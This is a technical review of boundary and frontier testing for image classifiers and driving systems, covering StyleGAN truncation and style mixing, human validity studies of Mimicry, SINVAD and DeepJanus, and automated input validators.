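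The usual implementation of class-conditional StyleGAN2 stores a single average of the latent codes w, as a vector of 512 numbers. It updates this average during training with the codes from every batch, regardless of class, and truncation later pulls every code towards it. In the design of Karras and colleagues, the class affects the image only through w, so truncation weakens the class information along with everything else in w.

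Suppose some number in w averages 1.0 for 5s and −1.0 for 6s, with an overall average of 0. Truncation at ψ = 0.5 moves the two class averages to 0.5 and −0.5. The classes are still on opposite sides of 0, but the generator learned to draw a clear 5 at around 1.0 and may draw something less definite at 0.5.

In *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs*, Dobler, Hübscher and colleagues (2022) saw this happen with a generator trained on about 80,000 paintings. As they lowered ψ, flower paintings gradually stopped showing flowers, and the overall average was not a good painting. They then computed a separate average for each class, which needs only the small mapping network. Truncating towards the flower average kept the flowers and made them clearer. Their evidence is a few rows of pictures, but the formula predicts the same effect.

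A shared average can also distort images within one class. Mokady, Cohen-Or and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Distilled StyleGAN* that their average parrot was green, so truncation gave all parrots greenish feathers and sometimes produced colour combinations that no parrot has. They grouped the codes into clusters and pulled each code towards its own cluster's average, which consistently gave better Fréchet distances than using a single average. Katzir, Perepelook and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-level Latent Space Structuring for Generative Control*, learned separate clusters for the coarse, middle and fine layers.

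Merabishvili and colleagues' formula uses a single running average, and they don't mention class averages, so their truncation probably weakened the class information too. Their tool can restrict truncation to the lower layers and leave fine detail alone, but they don't say which layers they truncated for their main results.

### Truncation with style mixing

The first procedure combines truncation with style mixing and bisection. Before it starts, a seed has to pass a check without truncation: the classifier must assign it to the source class, with a high enough confidence and a large enough lead over the second class. The search then goes as follows:

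1. Choose several rival classes, those with the highest confidences after the source class.
2. Truncate the seed's code to a given ψ and generate the source image.
3. Truncate a rival's code to the same ψ and mix it into chosen layers of the source code, with a weight λ between 0 and 1.
4. Bisect over λ to find the smallest weight that changes the label.
5. If the mixed image is similar enough to the truncated source image, record the two as a frontier pair. Otherwise, try the next rival.

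The similarity test requires a structural similarity of 0.95, as in Mimicry 2024, and a pixel distance within 0.2. It compares the mixed image with the truncated source, so the original seed may look quite different from both. Truncation also makes the test easier to pass because it moves both codes towards the same average. This shrinks the distance between them by the factor ψ, so a given λ changes the code less.

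A rival class only supplies a direction, because the search accepts any label other than the source class.

### Lowering ψ until the label changes

The second procedure, first-flip search, uses truncation alone:

1. Generate the seed's image at ψ = 1 and skip the seed if its label is not the source class.
2. Lower ψ by one step, keeping the random code fixed, and classify the new image.
3. Stop at the first image whose label differs from the source class, and record it.

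Truncation is latent interpolation toward the average code instead of a target image, with t = 1 − ψ. It doesn't require rivals or a choice of layers, and it uses only a few images per seed. But if the label changes between ψ = 0.7 and ψ = 0.6, the search records the image at 0.6 without bisecting the interval to get closer to the boundary.

In one of the study's MNIST examples, people could not recognise the digit at ψ = 1, although the classifier gave it the intended label. At ψ = 0.55, people could recognise the digit, but the classifier gave it a different label. The second image shows a classifier failure on a readable digit. The two images still make a poor frontier pair, because the one at ψ = 1 isn't a valid digit.

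### Rescuing rejected seeds

The adaptive schedule retries seeds that fail the initial check. It lowers ψ from 1 through 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.50, and stops as soon as the image passes. If the check requires a lead of 0.20 over the second class, an image of a 5 with confidences of 0.52 in 5 and 0.40 in 6 fails, since its lead is 0.12. If the lead rises to 0.22 at ψ = 0.90, the search keeps that version of the image and starts style mixing from it.

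Merabishvili and colleagues argue that rescued seeds tend to lie near the boundary. This is plausible because a rescued seed was often ambiguous at first and has only just passed the check. In the Mimicry 2024 experiments, less confident seeds led to far more similar pairs. But the truncation study doesn't report the margins of the rescued seeds.

The paper's definitions of ψ* are confusing. It defines ψ* as the smallest ψ at which a seed keeps its label, but a search that lowers ψ and stops at the first acceptable image finds the largest acceptable ψ. In the first-flip procedure, ψ* instead means the level at which the seed loses its label.

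### The experiment

The team tested classifiers on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using class-conditional StyleGAN2 generators from the Mimicry project. The classifiers were a small convolutional network for the two greyscale datasets and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The paper also attributes these classifiers to Mimicry 2025, but Weißl and colleagues used WideResNet-50-2 throughout in that work.

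Each run continued until it had 25 frontier pairs. Two annotators, who didn't know how the images were made, then judged whether each image with a changed label was a valid example of its source class. They settled disagreements by discussion. The study calls the accepted images valid, but the annotators were asked whether an image still belonged to its source class, so a clear 6 that started as a 5 should get a "no". The table therefore labels these pairs "confirmed".

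| Setting | MNIST, confirmed of 25 | MNIST, seeds | FashionMNIST, confirmed of 25 | FashionMNIST, seeds | CIFAR-10, confirmed of 25 | CIFAR-10, seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 504 | 23 | 431 | 13 | 275 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 12 | 518 | 24 | 502 | 13 | 249 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 461 | 25 | 718 | 16 | 252 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 14 | 549 | 25 | 706 | 15 | 249 |
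| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 455 | 24 | 392 | 17 | 158 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 448 | 25 | 526 | 16 | 118 |
| Mixing, adaptive | 15 | 161 | 22 | 169 | 13 | 255 |
| First-flip | 19 | 499 | 25 | 93 | 16 | 266 |

On MNIST, truncation to ψ = 0.6 raised the number of confirmed pairs from 11 to 20. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, according to an exact test. But 0.6 was the best of five levels, and the result is not significant after correcting for five comparisons. The broader pattern is more convincing, since the four levels from 0.8 to 0.5 together gave 67 confirmed pairs out of 100, compared with 23 out of 50 at 1.0 and 0.9. Truncation probably helps on MNIST, but the data aren't enough to show that 0.6 is better than 0.5 or 0.8.

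FashionMNIST left little room for improvement, because annotators accepted 23 of 25 pairs without truncation. On CIFAR-10, the best truncation level added only four confirmed pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

If every seed has the same chance of success, the number needed for 25 pairs varies by about 20% between runs by chance alone. The fixed levels on MNIST needed 448 to 549 seeds, and the differences between them are well within that range. The adaptive schedule's 161 seeds on MNIST and first-flip's 93 on FashionMNIST are far outside it. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive schedule needed 255 seeds instead of 275 and gave the same 13 confirmed pairs, so it made essentially no difference. Fixed truncation to 0.5 needed only 118 seeds.

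Of the adaptive schedule's 15 confirmed pairs on MNIST, 12 came from rescued seeds. The schedule saves less computation than one might infer from the seed counts, because a rescued seed may need up to nine images before the search begins. The annotators judged 25 pairs in every run, which is 1.7 for each confirmed pair under the adaptive schedule and 1.25 at ψ = 0.6. By that count the fixed level saved more of their time, although Merabishvili and colleagues also say that the adaptive schedule minimises human effort.

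The team measured variety with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, averaged over pairs of confirmed images. Without truncation, the average was 0.194 on MNIST, 0.240 on FashionMNIST and 0.424 on CIFAR-10. At ψ = 0.5, it fell to 0.143, 0.170 and 0.338. The adaptive schedule largely avoided this loss, averaging 0.252, 0.214 and 0.421. These averages are rough, especially if the team computed them within each class, as the paper's definition suggests, because 11 images spread over ten classes leave very few pairs to compare.

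### What the fault rate measures

The paper defines its fault rate as the share of human-validated images that the classifier mislabels. Under that definition every rate would be 100%, because the annotators only saw images whose label had already changed. In all 24 rows, the printed rate instead equals the number of confirmed pairs divided by the number of seeds tried, apart from rounding. For example, the rate for MNIST without truncation is 11 / 504 = 2.18%.

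This rate combines how often the search finds a pair with how often people confirm it. Separating the two makes the results easier to interpret:

| Dataset and setting | Pairs found per 100 seeds | Share confirmed | Confirmed pairs per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no truncation | 5.0 | 44% | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ψ = 0.6 | 5.5 | 80% | 4.4 |
| MNIST, adaptive | 15.5 | 60% | 9.3 |
| FashionMNIST, no truncation | 5.8 | 92% | 5.3 |
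| FashionMNIST, first-flip | 26.9 | 100% | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, no truncation | 9.1 | 52% | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ψ = 0.5 | 21.2 | 64% | 13.6 |

On MNIST, fixed truncation mainly improved the images, while the adaptive schedule mainly found pairs faster. On CIFAR-10, stronger truncation more than doubled the number of pairs found, perhaps because the codes were closer together, which made the similarity test easier to pass.

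The text and the table disagree in several places:

- The text gives 42 seeds per confirmed pair for MNIST without truncation, but 504 / 11 is 45.8.
- For FashionMNIST, the text describes a drop from 526 seeds at ψ = 0.6 to 161. In the table, 526 belongs to ψ = 0.5, and the adaptive schedule used 169.
- The setup describes 20 seeds per class for MNIST and FashionMNIST, or 200 in total, but the table lists up to 718. The count may include repeated attempts with the same seed.
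- The abstract states that mixing has a higher fault rate than truncation alone, while the comparison later in the paper calls first-flip the most efficient at finding faults.

Both statements about efficiency are partly right. First-flip has a higher rate than mixing without truncation on all three datasets. The best mixing setting has a higher rate than first-flip on MNIST (9.3% against 3.8%) and CIFAR-10 (13.5% against 6.0%), but a lower one on FashionMNIST (13.0% against 26.8%).

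### Why truncation alone changes labels

About one in four FashionMNIST seeds changed label under truncation. It is odd that first-flip works at all, because truncation should make an image more typical and the classifier more confident, as Merabishvili and colleagues note.

One explanation is the shared average. If a coat moves towards a code that belongs to no class, it may lose some of what distinguishes it from a shirt. The classifier may then change its label while an annotator still accepts the image as a coat. FashionMNIST has several classes that are this similar, which could be why the method did so well there. But the annotators confirmed all 25 images, so the images can't have lost all their class information.

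A seed close to a winding boundary might also cross it when moved in almost any direction, even toward the average of its own class. Repeating the search with one average per class would distinguish the two explanations. If most of the label changes disappeared, the shared average would be their main cause.

The shared average also limits which boundaries first-flip can test. All seeds, whatever their class, move towards the same code, so many of them may end up with the same few labels. Mimicry 2025 instead bases its direction on the classifier's second choice for each seed. A tester could find out where the paths lead with a single query, by classifying the image made from the average code. Merabishvili and colleagues don't report which labels their first-flip images received, so the 25 confirmed FashionMNIST images could represent many boundaries or only one or two.

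## What people see in the generated images

A changed label is an error only if the image still shows the source class. If a search has turned a 5 into a readable 6, the label 6 is correct, but the search tool still counts a failure because it treats only the source class as correct.

Merabishvili and colleagues asked annotators whether each generated image still belonged to its source class, while both Mimicry studies asked people which class they saw. Duan and colleagues ran no human study and treated a changed label as a sign of instability rather than a definite error.

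### Five possible answers

For a search from 5 towards 6, the tester's conclusion depends on what people see:

| People see | The classifier answers 6 | The classifier is equally confident in 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A 5, the source class | The classifier is wrong | It is unsure about a digit that people find clear |
| A 6, the target class | The classifier is right | It still gives 5 too much confidence |
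| Both a 5 and a 6 | Neither 5 nor 6 is a clear error | Its doubt matches what people see |
| Another class, such as an 8 | The classifier is wrong, but the correct label is now 8 | It favours two wrong classes |
| Nothing recognisable | No correct label exists | The tie reveals nothing about 5s and 6s |

An image counts as valid under any of the first four answers, because people recognise some digit in it, but only the first answer clearly shows that the image kept its label. A high validity rate therefore doesn't show how many of the changed labels are errors.

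A group can also be split between two classes even if no individual finds the image ambiguous. If half of the participants see a 5 and the other half see a 6, the tester has no agreed label to check the classifier's output against.

### The 2024 questionnaire

Abdellatif and colleagues recruited 17 people from their personal contacts and prepared 36 images for each of the four datasets. For CIFAR-10, all 36 came from Mimicry. For each of the other three datasets, 18 came from Mimicry and 18 from DeepJanus. Each participant received a random selection of images and either named the class of each one or marked it as unrecognisable.

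Overall, participants found about 81% of Mimicry's images valid, and about 65% still showed the source class. These are the rates for searches that accepted any new label, with validity first and label preservation second:

| Dataset | Partial-confidence seeds, within the similarity limit | Partial-confidence seeds, outside it | Full-confidence seeds, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.93 |
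| FashionMNIST | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| SVHN | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.40 |

For partial-confidence seeds, pairs within the similarity limit kept the source class more often on every dataset except SVHN. Mimicry changed the label for all 100 full-confidence CIFAR-10 seeds, but people saw the source class only 40% of the time, so many of the label changes were probably not classifier errors.

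The individual entries are unreliable because 18 images spread over up to eight configurations leave only two or three for each. One odd image could explain the exception on SVHN.

Two of the published tables also conflict. In the table of configurations, Mimicry's validity is always at least 0.90 on FashionMNIST and never above 0.90 on SVHN. In the comparison with DeepJanus, it is 0.78 on FashionMNIST and 0.94 on SVHN. Someone may have swapped these last two values. As printed, Mimicry scored higher than DeepJanus on both validity and label preservation for all three shared datasets.

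### The 2025 study

For the revised tool, Weißl and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 of the 30 recruits for each dataset gave usable answers. They judged ten images from each tool and ticked every class they saw, or "Not applicable". The study used four measures:

- **Label preservation:** how often people saw the source class.
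- **Target preservation:** how often they saw the target class.
- **Boundary preservation:** how often they saw either of these two classes.
- **Validity:** how often they saw any class of the task.

The last column below is validity minus boundary preservation, which is roughly how often people saw only some other class.

| Dataset | Tool | Label | Target | Boundary | Validity | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
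| MNIST | Mimicry | 0.460 | 0.422 | 0.882 | 0.965 | 0.083 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 0.360 | 0.268 | 0.628 | 0.790 | 0.162 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 0.690 | 0.090 | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.050 |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.697 | 0.944 | 0.247 |
| FashionMNIST | SINVAD | 0.272 | 0.210 | 0.481 | 0.757 | 0.276 |
| FashionMNIST | DeepJanus | 0.266 | 0.207 | 0.474 | 0.816 | 0.342 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.565 | 0.865 | 0.300 |
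| SVHN | SINVAD | 0.134 | 0.233 | 0.366 | 0.673 | 0.307 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0.328 | 0.078 | 0.405 | 0.790 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0.470 | 0.089 | 0.559 | 0.803 | 0.244 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 0.255 | 0.120 | 0.375 | 0.589 | 0.214 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 0.188 | 0.064 | 0.252 | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 0.243 | 0.064 | 0.307 | 0.707 | 0.400 |

Mimicry had the highest validity on every dataset, though its lead on ImageNet was negligible. DeepJanus kept the source class more often on MNIST and SVHN.

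Mimicry's nearly even split on MNIST, 0.460 against 0.422, has two possible explanations. All ten images may have looked halfway between two digits, in which case the classifier's uncertainty was reasonable. Or about half may have looked clearly like the source and half clearly like the target, in which case the classifier was uncertain about images that people could read. The tester would need the answers for each image to tell which explanation is right.

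Readers also cannot tell from the table how often people saw both classes in one image. In every row, boundary preservation equals the sum of label and target preservation, apart from rounding. It would be lower than this sum if answers with both classes ticked had counted once in each of the three columns. So either hardly anyone ticked both, or the scoring split such answers or counted them twice.

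Ten images per tool is a small sample, no matter how many people look at them. In the worst case, everyone sees one of the two classes in some images and nobody does in the rest. A boundary preservation of 0.25 would then have a standard error of about 0.14. SINVAD's lead of 0.055 over Mimicry on ImageNet is well below that.

### Valid images that show neither class

On ImageNet, people recognised some class in Mimicry's images 71% of the time, but one of the two intended classes only 25% of the time. Almost half of the answers therefore named a class that was neither the source nor the target. For example, a search from a tiger shark towards a stingray might produce something that people take for a hammerhead. That image still counts as valid, because hammerhead is one of the ten classes.

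Weißl and colleagues attribute the result to mixing features of two classes, which can produce objects that people find hard to recognise or have never seen. Another likely cause is that many people can't name the animals. The ten classes include three sharks and two rays, so a participant may mistake even a perfect image of a tiger shark for a great white. The table doesn't include results for unaltered photographs, which would have shown how common such mistakes are.

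When people named a class for Mimicry's ImageNet images, they chose the target class about 9% of the time. Guessing at random among ten classes would give about 10%, so there is no sign that people saw the target class in the images.

Weißl and colleagues explain that SINVAD preserved more labels on ImageNet because it mainly blurred existing photographs, which at 128 by 128 pixels still had enough detail for people to identify the original class. A tool can score better on label preservation, as on the escape ratio, by changing images less, so SINVAD's higher score doesn't make its images better tests. A classifier that fails on a blurred but recognisable fish has a weakness, but a tester could find it with an ordinary blur filter.

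### Why the two studies cannot be compared

Label preservation on MNIST was 0.95 in the 2024 comparison with DeepJanus and 0.460 in 2025. The classifiers were different, and the 2025 search aimed for equal confidence without the similarity limit used in 2024, so the lower figure doesn't show that the revised tool is worse.

The questions also differed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, a participant who saw a 5 with a hint of a 6 had to choose one class, and would probably have chosen 5. In 2025, the same participant could have ticked both, and if the scoring split such answers, the same image would have scored lower on label preservation. For a fair comparison, the same people would need to see images from both versions and answer the same question about them.

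### Does a generator keep images realistic?

Test tools search in latent space on the expectation that a generator trained on real images will produce realistic ones. Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested this in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* with five tools. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models, DLFuzz and DeepXplore change pixels, and DeepJanus changes outlines.

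Every search started from a 5 for the digit datasets and from a pizza for ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus could not handle ImageNet. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. The table gives the percentage of valid images, followed by the percentage of these that kept the seed's class:

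| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

The generative tools usually produced recognisable images, but SINVAD's result on SVHN shows that recognisable images can still be poor tests. People agreed that 67 of its 100 images were valid house numbers, but only about six of these still showed a 5. In most of the others, the search had turned the 5 into a different digit, so the classifier had not mislabelled a 5, which was the error SINVAD counted.

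SINVAD's 60% on ImageNet is six out of ten images, excluding another ten on which the judges disagreed. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD let the generator's internal values go outside their range in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents.

DLFuzz, which doesn't use a generative model, had the highest or joint-highest validity on every dataset. Its label preservation on SVHN was 50%, which suggests that people often misread these small, cluttered images even when a tool has barely altered them.

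An image can also be valid without being realistic. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered dog that people still recognise as an animal but looks extremely unrealistic. Studies that ask people only for an image's class therefore can't confirm that a generator's images are realistic.

Newer generators still produce many valid images that do not preserve the original class. In one ImageNet test, Maryam and colleagues started from teddy bears and used the larger of their two step sizes. The adversarial generator produced 85 images with a changed label, of which 71 were valid but only 23 still showed a teddy bear. The diffusion model produced 87, of which 82 were valid and 46 still showed a teddy bear.

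### Whether a tie should look ambiguous

Kang and colleagues argue that boundary images from a good generator should confuse people as well as the classifier. They reason that a search limited to realistic images cannot use meaningless noise to fool the classifier, so the images it produces must really be ambiguous.

They tested this on handwritten digits and letters. SINVAD and two adversarial attacks started from the same seeds and moved towards the same boundaries. More than 500 people then rated how much each image resembled the source and target classes, from 1 to 5. The confusion score was:

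confusion = 5 − |target rating − source rating|

An image rated 3 for both classes scores 5, and one rated 5 for one class and 1 for the other scores 1. SINVAD's images were more confusing than those of the stronger competitor, with a Cliff's delta of 0.259 for digits and 0.297 for letters. For digits, a random SINVAD image would score higher than a random image from the competitor about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

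A scribble rated 1 for both classes would also get the maximum score of 5. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures confusion between two classes, not validity, so it supports their claim about realism only indirectly.

The argument also assumes that the classifier works well on realistic images, which is what a tester wants to find out. If that were always true, a boundary image would never expose a fault, because people would also find every such image ambiguous.

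Weißl and colleagues reply that equal confidence need not look ambiguous to people. They observed that the other tools' images got worse as the classifier's confidences became more ambiguous, but Mimicry's did not. They based this on a few example pictures, though their human study offers some support. On CIFAR-10, people saw the source class in Mimicry's images about five times as often as the target, although the search aimed for equal confidence. On MNIST, people were almost as divided as the classifier, which fits Kang and colleagues' view better.

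### Replacing human judges

Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training data and rejects any image the autoencoder rebuilds badly. DAIV sets its threshold using a second, unrelated dataset, while SelfOracle sets it from an accepted rate of false alarms.

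The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but their errors were systematic:

- On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including those that people found meaningless. The training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder can rebuild almost anything.
- On MNIST, they rejected many readable digits from DeepXplore because the background was not completely black.
- On SVHN, DAIV accepted none of DeepJanus's black and white digits and SelfOracle accepted one, although people found 61% valid.

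Validators that check whether an image resembles the training data are a weak test of generative tools, because those tools learn to imitate the same data. They also can't detect when a 5 has become an ordinary 6, because they don't check which digit the image shows. Maryam and colleagues rejected such validators for these reasons and relied on people to judge the images.

Distance from the seed isn't a reliable substitute either. By Duan and colleagues' measure of semantic drift, Mimicry's images were further from their seeds than SINVAD's on MNIST (0.159 against 0.135) and CIFAR-10 (0.142 against 0.124). In the 2025 human study, however, people saw the source class more often in Mimicry's images than in SINVAD's on both datasets. The images came from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

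*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that combines several measures of image similarity and is trained by active learning, in which people label a limited number of images. Its average accuracy was at least 12.9% higher than that of earlier methods, with 7.5% coming from the active learning. The validator separates valid from invalid images, so a tester would still have to check each image's class.

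Weißl and colleagues suggest using large language models as judges to corroborate human answers on complex datasets. Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, tested a version of this with models that accept both images and text. They had the models relabel images near a decision boundary and compared the models' answers with people's. People answered 1,069 questions in total across this task and another. All but one of the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

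That is promising, because relabelling covers both validity and preservation. But Chen and colleagues consider general models unreliable on questions that require expert knowledge, such as identifying dog breeds or reading medical images. Telling sharks and rays apart may be a similar problem, and the human answers most need corroboration on those ImageNet classes.

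## What boundary images reveal that a search for errors does not

An error search looks for images that a classifier mislabels, while a boundary search also locates where the label changes. Suppose a tester rotates a drawing of a 5 and finds that the classifier mislabels it at 70 degrees. If people can't read the digit at that angle either, the tester will probably dismiss the error. Bisection might then show that the classifier already fails at 32 degrees, where people still read a 5 easily. This is a clear defect that the tester could not have inferred from the image at 70 degrees.

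Locating the boundary can help a tester see how far correct behaviour extends, which classes the classifier confuses and what kind of change alters its prediction. It is much less useful for estimating how many errors the classifier makes.

### How DeepJanus explores the frontier

DeepJanus, the tool with which Riccio and Tonella introduced frontier pairs, changes images by moving the control points that shape curves, instead of editing pixels or latent codes. For a digit, a tracing program turns the image into outlines made of Bézier curves, each with a few control points. DeepJanus moves one point, which bends a stroke slightly, and converts the result back to 28 by 28 pixels. For the self-driving car, the curve is the centre line of a road, drawn smoothly through several control points. A simulator builds the road and tests whether the car stays in its lane.

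Each candidate in the search is a pair:

1. Copy a seed that the system handles correctly, and move a control point in one of the two copies.
2. Run the system on both members and score the pair.
3. Select the better pairs, move a control point in one member of each, and score the new pairs.
4. Store pairs that straddle the frontier in an archive, which rejects near-duplicates.
5. Replace some of the worst pairs with fresh ones, preferably from seeds that have not yet produced an archived pair.

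The closeness score multiplies a behaviour value for one member by the value for the other. For digits, this value is the margin. For the car, it is half the lane's width minus the car's largest distance from the lane's centre, so it becomes negative when the car leaves its lane. If the product is positive, it is the score, and otherwise the score is −1. DeepJanus tries to make the score as small as possible:

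| Invented pair of digits | First margin | Second margin | Closeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clearly correct | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Both barely correct | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.20 | −0.10 | −1 |
| One clearly correct, one clearly wrong | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Both wrong | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.12 |

A pair that straddles the frontier scores better than one that has moved entirely past it, so the search stays near where behaviour changes. But every straddling pair scores −1 regardless of its margins, so the score doesn't favour near-ties. This may help explain why Weißl and colleagues measured larger boundary distances for DeepJanus than for Mimicry.

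DeepJanus tries to maximise the other score, which rewards variety across pairs and similarity within them:

quality = distance to the nearest archived pair − k × distance between the two members

For digits, k is 0.1, so a pair at a distance of 5.0 from the archive scores 4.8 if its members are 2.0 apart and 4.4 if they are 6.0 apart. A unit of variety therefore counts ten times as much as a unit of similarity. For roads, where k is 0.01, it counts a hundred times as much. Riccio and Tonella added the variety term because early searches without it covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

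### A good and a weak version of two systems

Riccio and Tonella compared two digit classifiers with the same design and training images. One had a test accuracy of 84.34% because it was trained with a much lower learning rate, while the other reached 99.11%. They also trained two driving systems, a weak one on a single wavy road and a good one on a richer collection that included 30 varied types of road.

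For the digits, 20 people each looked at nine misclassified frontier images, named the digit and rated their confidence from −2 to 2. An image counted as valid only if the person named the seed's digit, so this tested whether the label was preserved. For the roads, Riccio and Tonella used the American guideline for a speed of 15 miles per hour, which requires curves to have a radius of at least 47 feet.

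They also measured the size of each frontier by its radius, the average distance of its members from a simple reference, either a digit in a handwriting-like font or a straight road. The inner radius uses the members that the system handled correctly, and the outer radius uses those on which it failed.

| | Good digit classifier | Weak digit classifier | Good driving system | Weak driving system |
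|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs among the failures | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |
| Inner radius | 10.58 | 10.28 | 55.97 | 52.85 |
| Outer radius | 10.60 | 10.33 | 57.24 | 55.57 |

The good driving system failed only on roads that break the guideline, with one exception, which met it by less than five inches. About a quarter of the weak system's frontier roads met the guideline.

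The digit result is weaker. People recognised 77% of the good classifier's frontier images and 91% of the weak one's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014), although only one person judged each image. But the weak classifier makes nearly 18 times as many errors on the test set. The share of valid frontier images describes where a classifier begins to fail, not how often ordinary images reach that point.

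People's confidence separated the two classifiers better. For the images they recognised, it averaged 0.46 on the good classifier's frontier and 1.52 on the weak one's. In another survey, pairs of judges compared one image from each frontier. Both judges found the weak classifier's digit easier to read in 77 of 100 comparisons and the good classifier's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. For roads, the numbers were 79, 9 and 12. These totals probably include attention checks, because the surveys are described as having 90 real comparisons and ten checks with obvious answers for each system, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

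The radii differ in the same direction, but the outer radius of the good digit classifier is only 2.6% larger. This difference is statistically significant because the radius varied little over ten runs. For the driving systems, the inner radius differs significantly (p = 0.018) but the outer one does not (p = 0.093), although the paper's text calls both differences significant. Much of a radius of about 10.6 may also be the ordinary distance between a printed digit and a handwritten one. Measuring from each pair's own seed would remove that distance. However, Riccio and Tonella tried other references and reached the same conclusions.

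DLFuzz, run from the same seeds for comparison, changes pixels until the classifier fails. The outer radius of its images was 9.89 for the good classifier and 9.98 for the weak one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.385). By this measure, the errors did not reveal which classifier was better. However, the experiment does not show that searching for the frontier caused the tools' different results, because DLFuzz also has no score for variety and does not work with drawn strokes.

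### When the frontier lies outside the validity domain

Riccio and Tonella consider the quality check passed if a system fails only on inputs outside its validity domain. If a search starts from inputs the system handles well, moves outwards in many directions and finds the first failures only on impossible roads, that is evidence that the system can handle the possible ones. An error search that finds the same impossible roads doesn't provide this evidence, because it may have skipped failures on ordinary roads.

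They connect this argument to ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 specification for the safety of assisted and autonomous driving. It requires developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that these are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures. Engineers can't find the unsafe situations by reading a neural network, as they could by reading the conditions in ordinary code. The frontier gives them a list of candidate situations whose plausibility they can judge.

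The evidence covers only what the search varied. All the simulated roads were flat, with clear weather and green grass on both sides, so the good driving system might still fail on an ordinary road in fog. A search can also miss a small pocket of failures among inputs that work. And a real road may break a design guideline, so a road outside the guideline isn't always implausible.

By the same standard, the digit classifier with 99.11% accuracy fails, because people could still read most of the images on its frontier. It can misclassify readable images and still have high test accuracy because the test set contains few such images, while DeepJanus searches for them.

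Boundaries can also distinguish systems that pass the same test. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) compared four versions of a driving network saved at different stages of training. All four could complete two laps of the training track, so a test that started the car normally on that track would have found no failures.

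The tool GenBo leaves the track unchanged and places the car at a different position, angle and speed before the network takes over. The network has recovered if the car then stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds. GenBo makes a pair of similar starting states gradually harder, then bisects the resulting series to find a pair in which the network recovers from one state but not the other. The two states differ by at most 40 centimetres in position, 3 kilometres per hour in speed and 7.2 degrees in angle.

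GenBo's radius combines how far the harder state is from the lane's centre, how fast the car moves and how much it points away from the road's direction. Each quantity is divided by its maximum. For a car one metre off the centre of a four-metre lane, at 24 of a possible 30 kilometres per hour and 10 of a possible 20 degrees, the values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5:

radius = √(0.5² + 0.8² + 0.5²) / √3 = 0.62

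A larger average radius means that the network can handle harder states before it fails. Biagiola and Tonella found that the boundary pairs of well-trained networks were significantly more challenging than those of poorly trained ones. An error search could also find failures by varying the starting state, but boundary pairs measure how hard a state must be before the failures begin.

### Which classes the classifier confuses

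A digit classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 100 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images. There are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, so each occurs about once on average. Counts this small hardly show which pairs of classes the classifier is most likely to confuse.

Kang and colleagues (2020) used the targeted version of SINVAD to run many searches from one digit and count how many produced an image that the classifier assigned to a chosen other digit. If 620 of 1,000 searches from a 4 produced an image classified as a 9, the success rate for this pair would be 62%. The success rates differed more visibly between pairs than the test errors did, and roughly matched how similar the digits look. For example, it is easier to draw a 4 that resembles a 9 than a 3 that resembles a 4.

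They then deliberately mixed the labels of 0s and 1s in the training data in varying proportions and trained a new network for each proportion. The success rate between the two digits rose closely in step with the amount of mixing, while the error on the ordinary test set changed only once they had mixed a large share of the labels.

A likely reason is that bad labels can move a boundary towards the test images without yet moving it past them. The test error then stays the same, but a search that starts from a 0 has a shorter distance to the boundary. If so, a tester could notice a fault in the training data before it causes visible errors.

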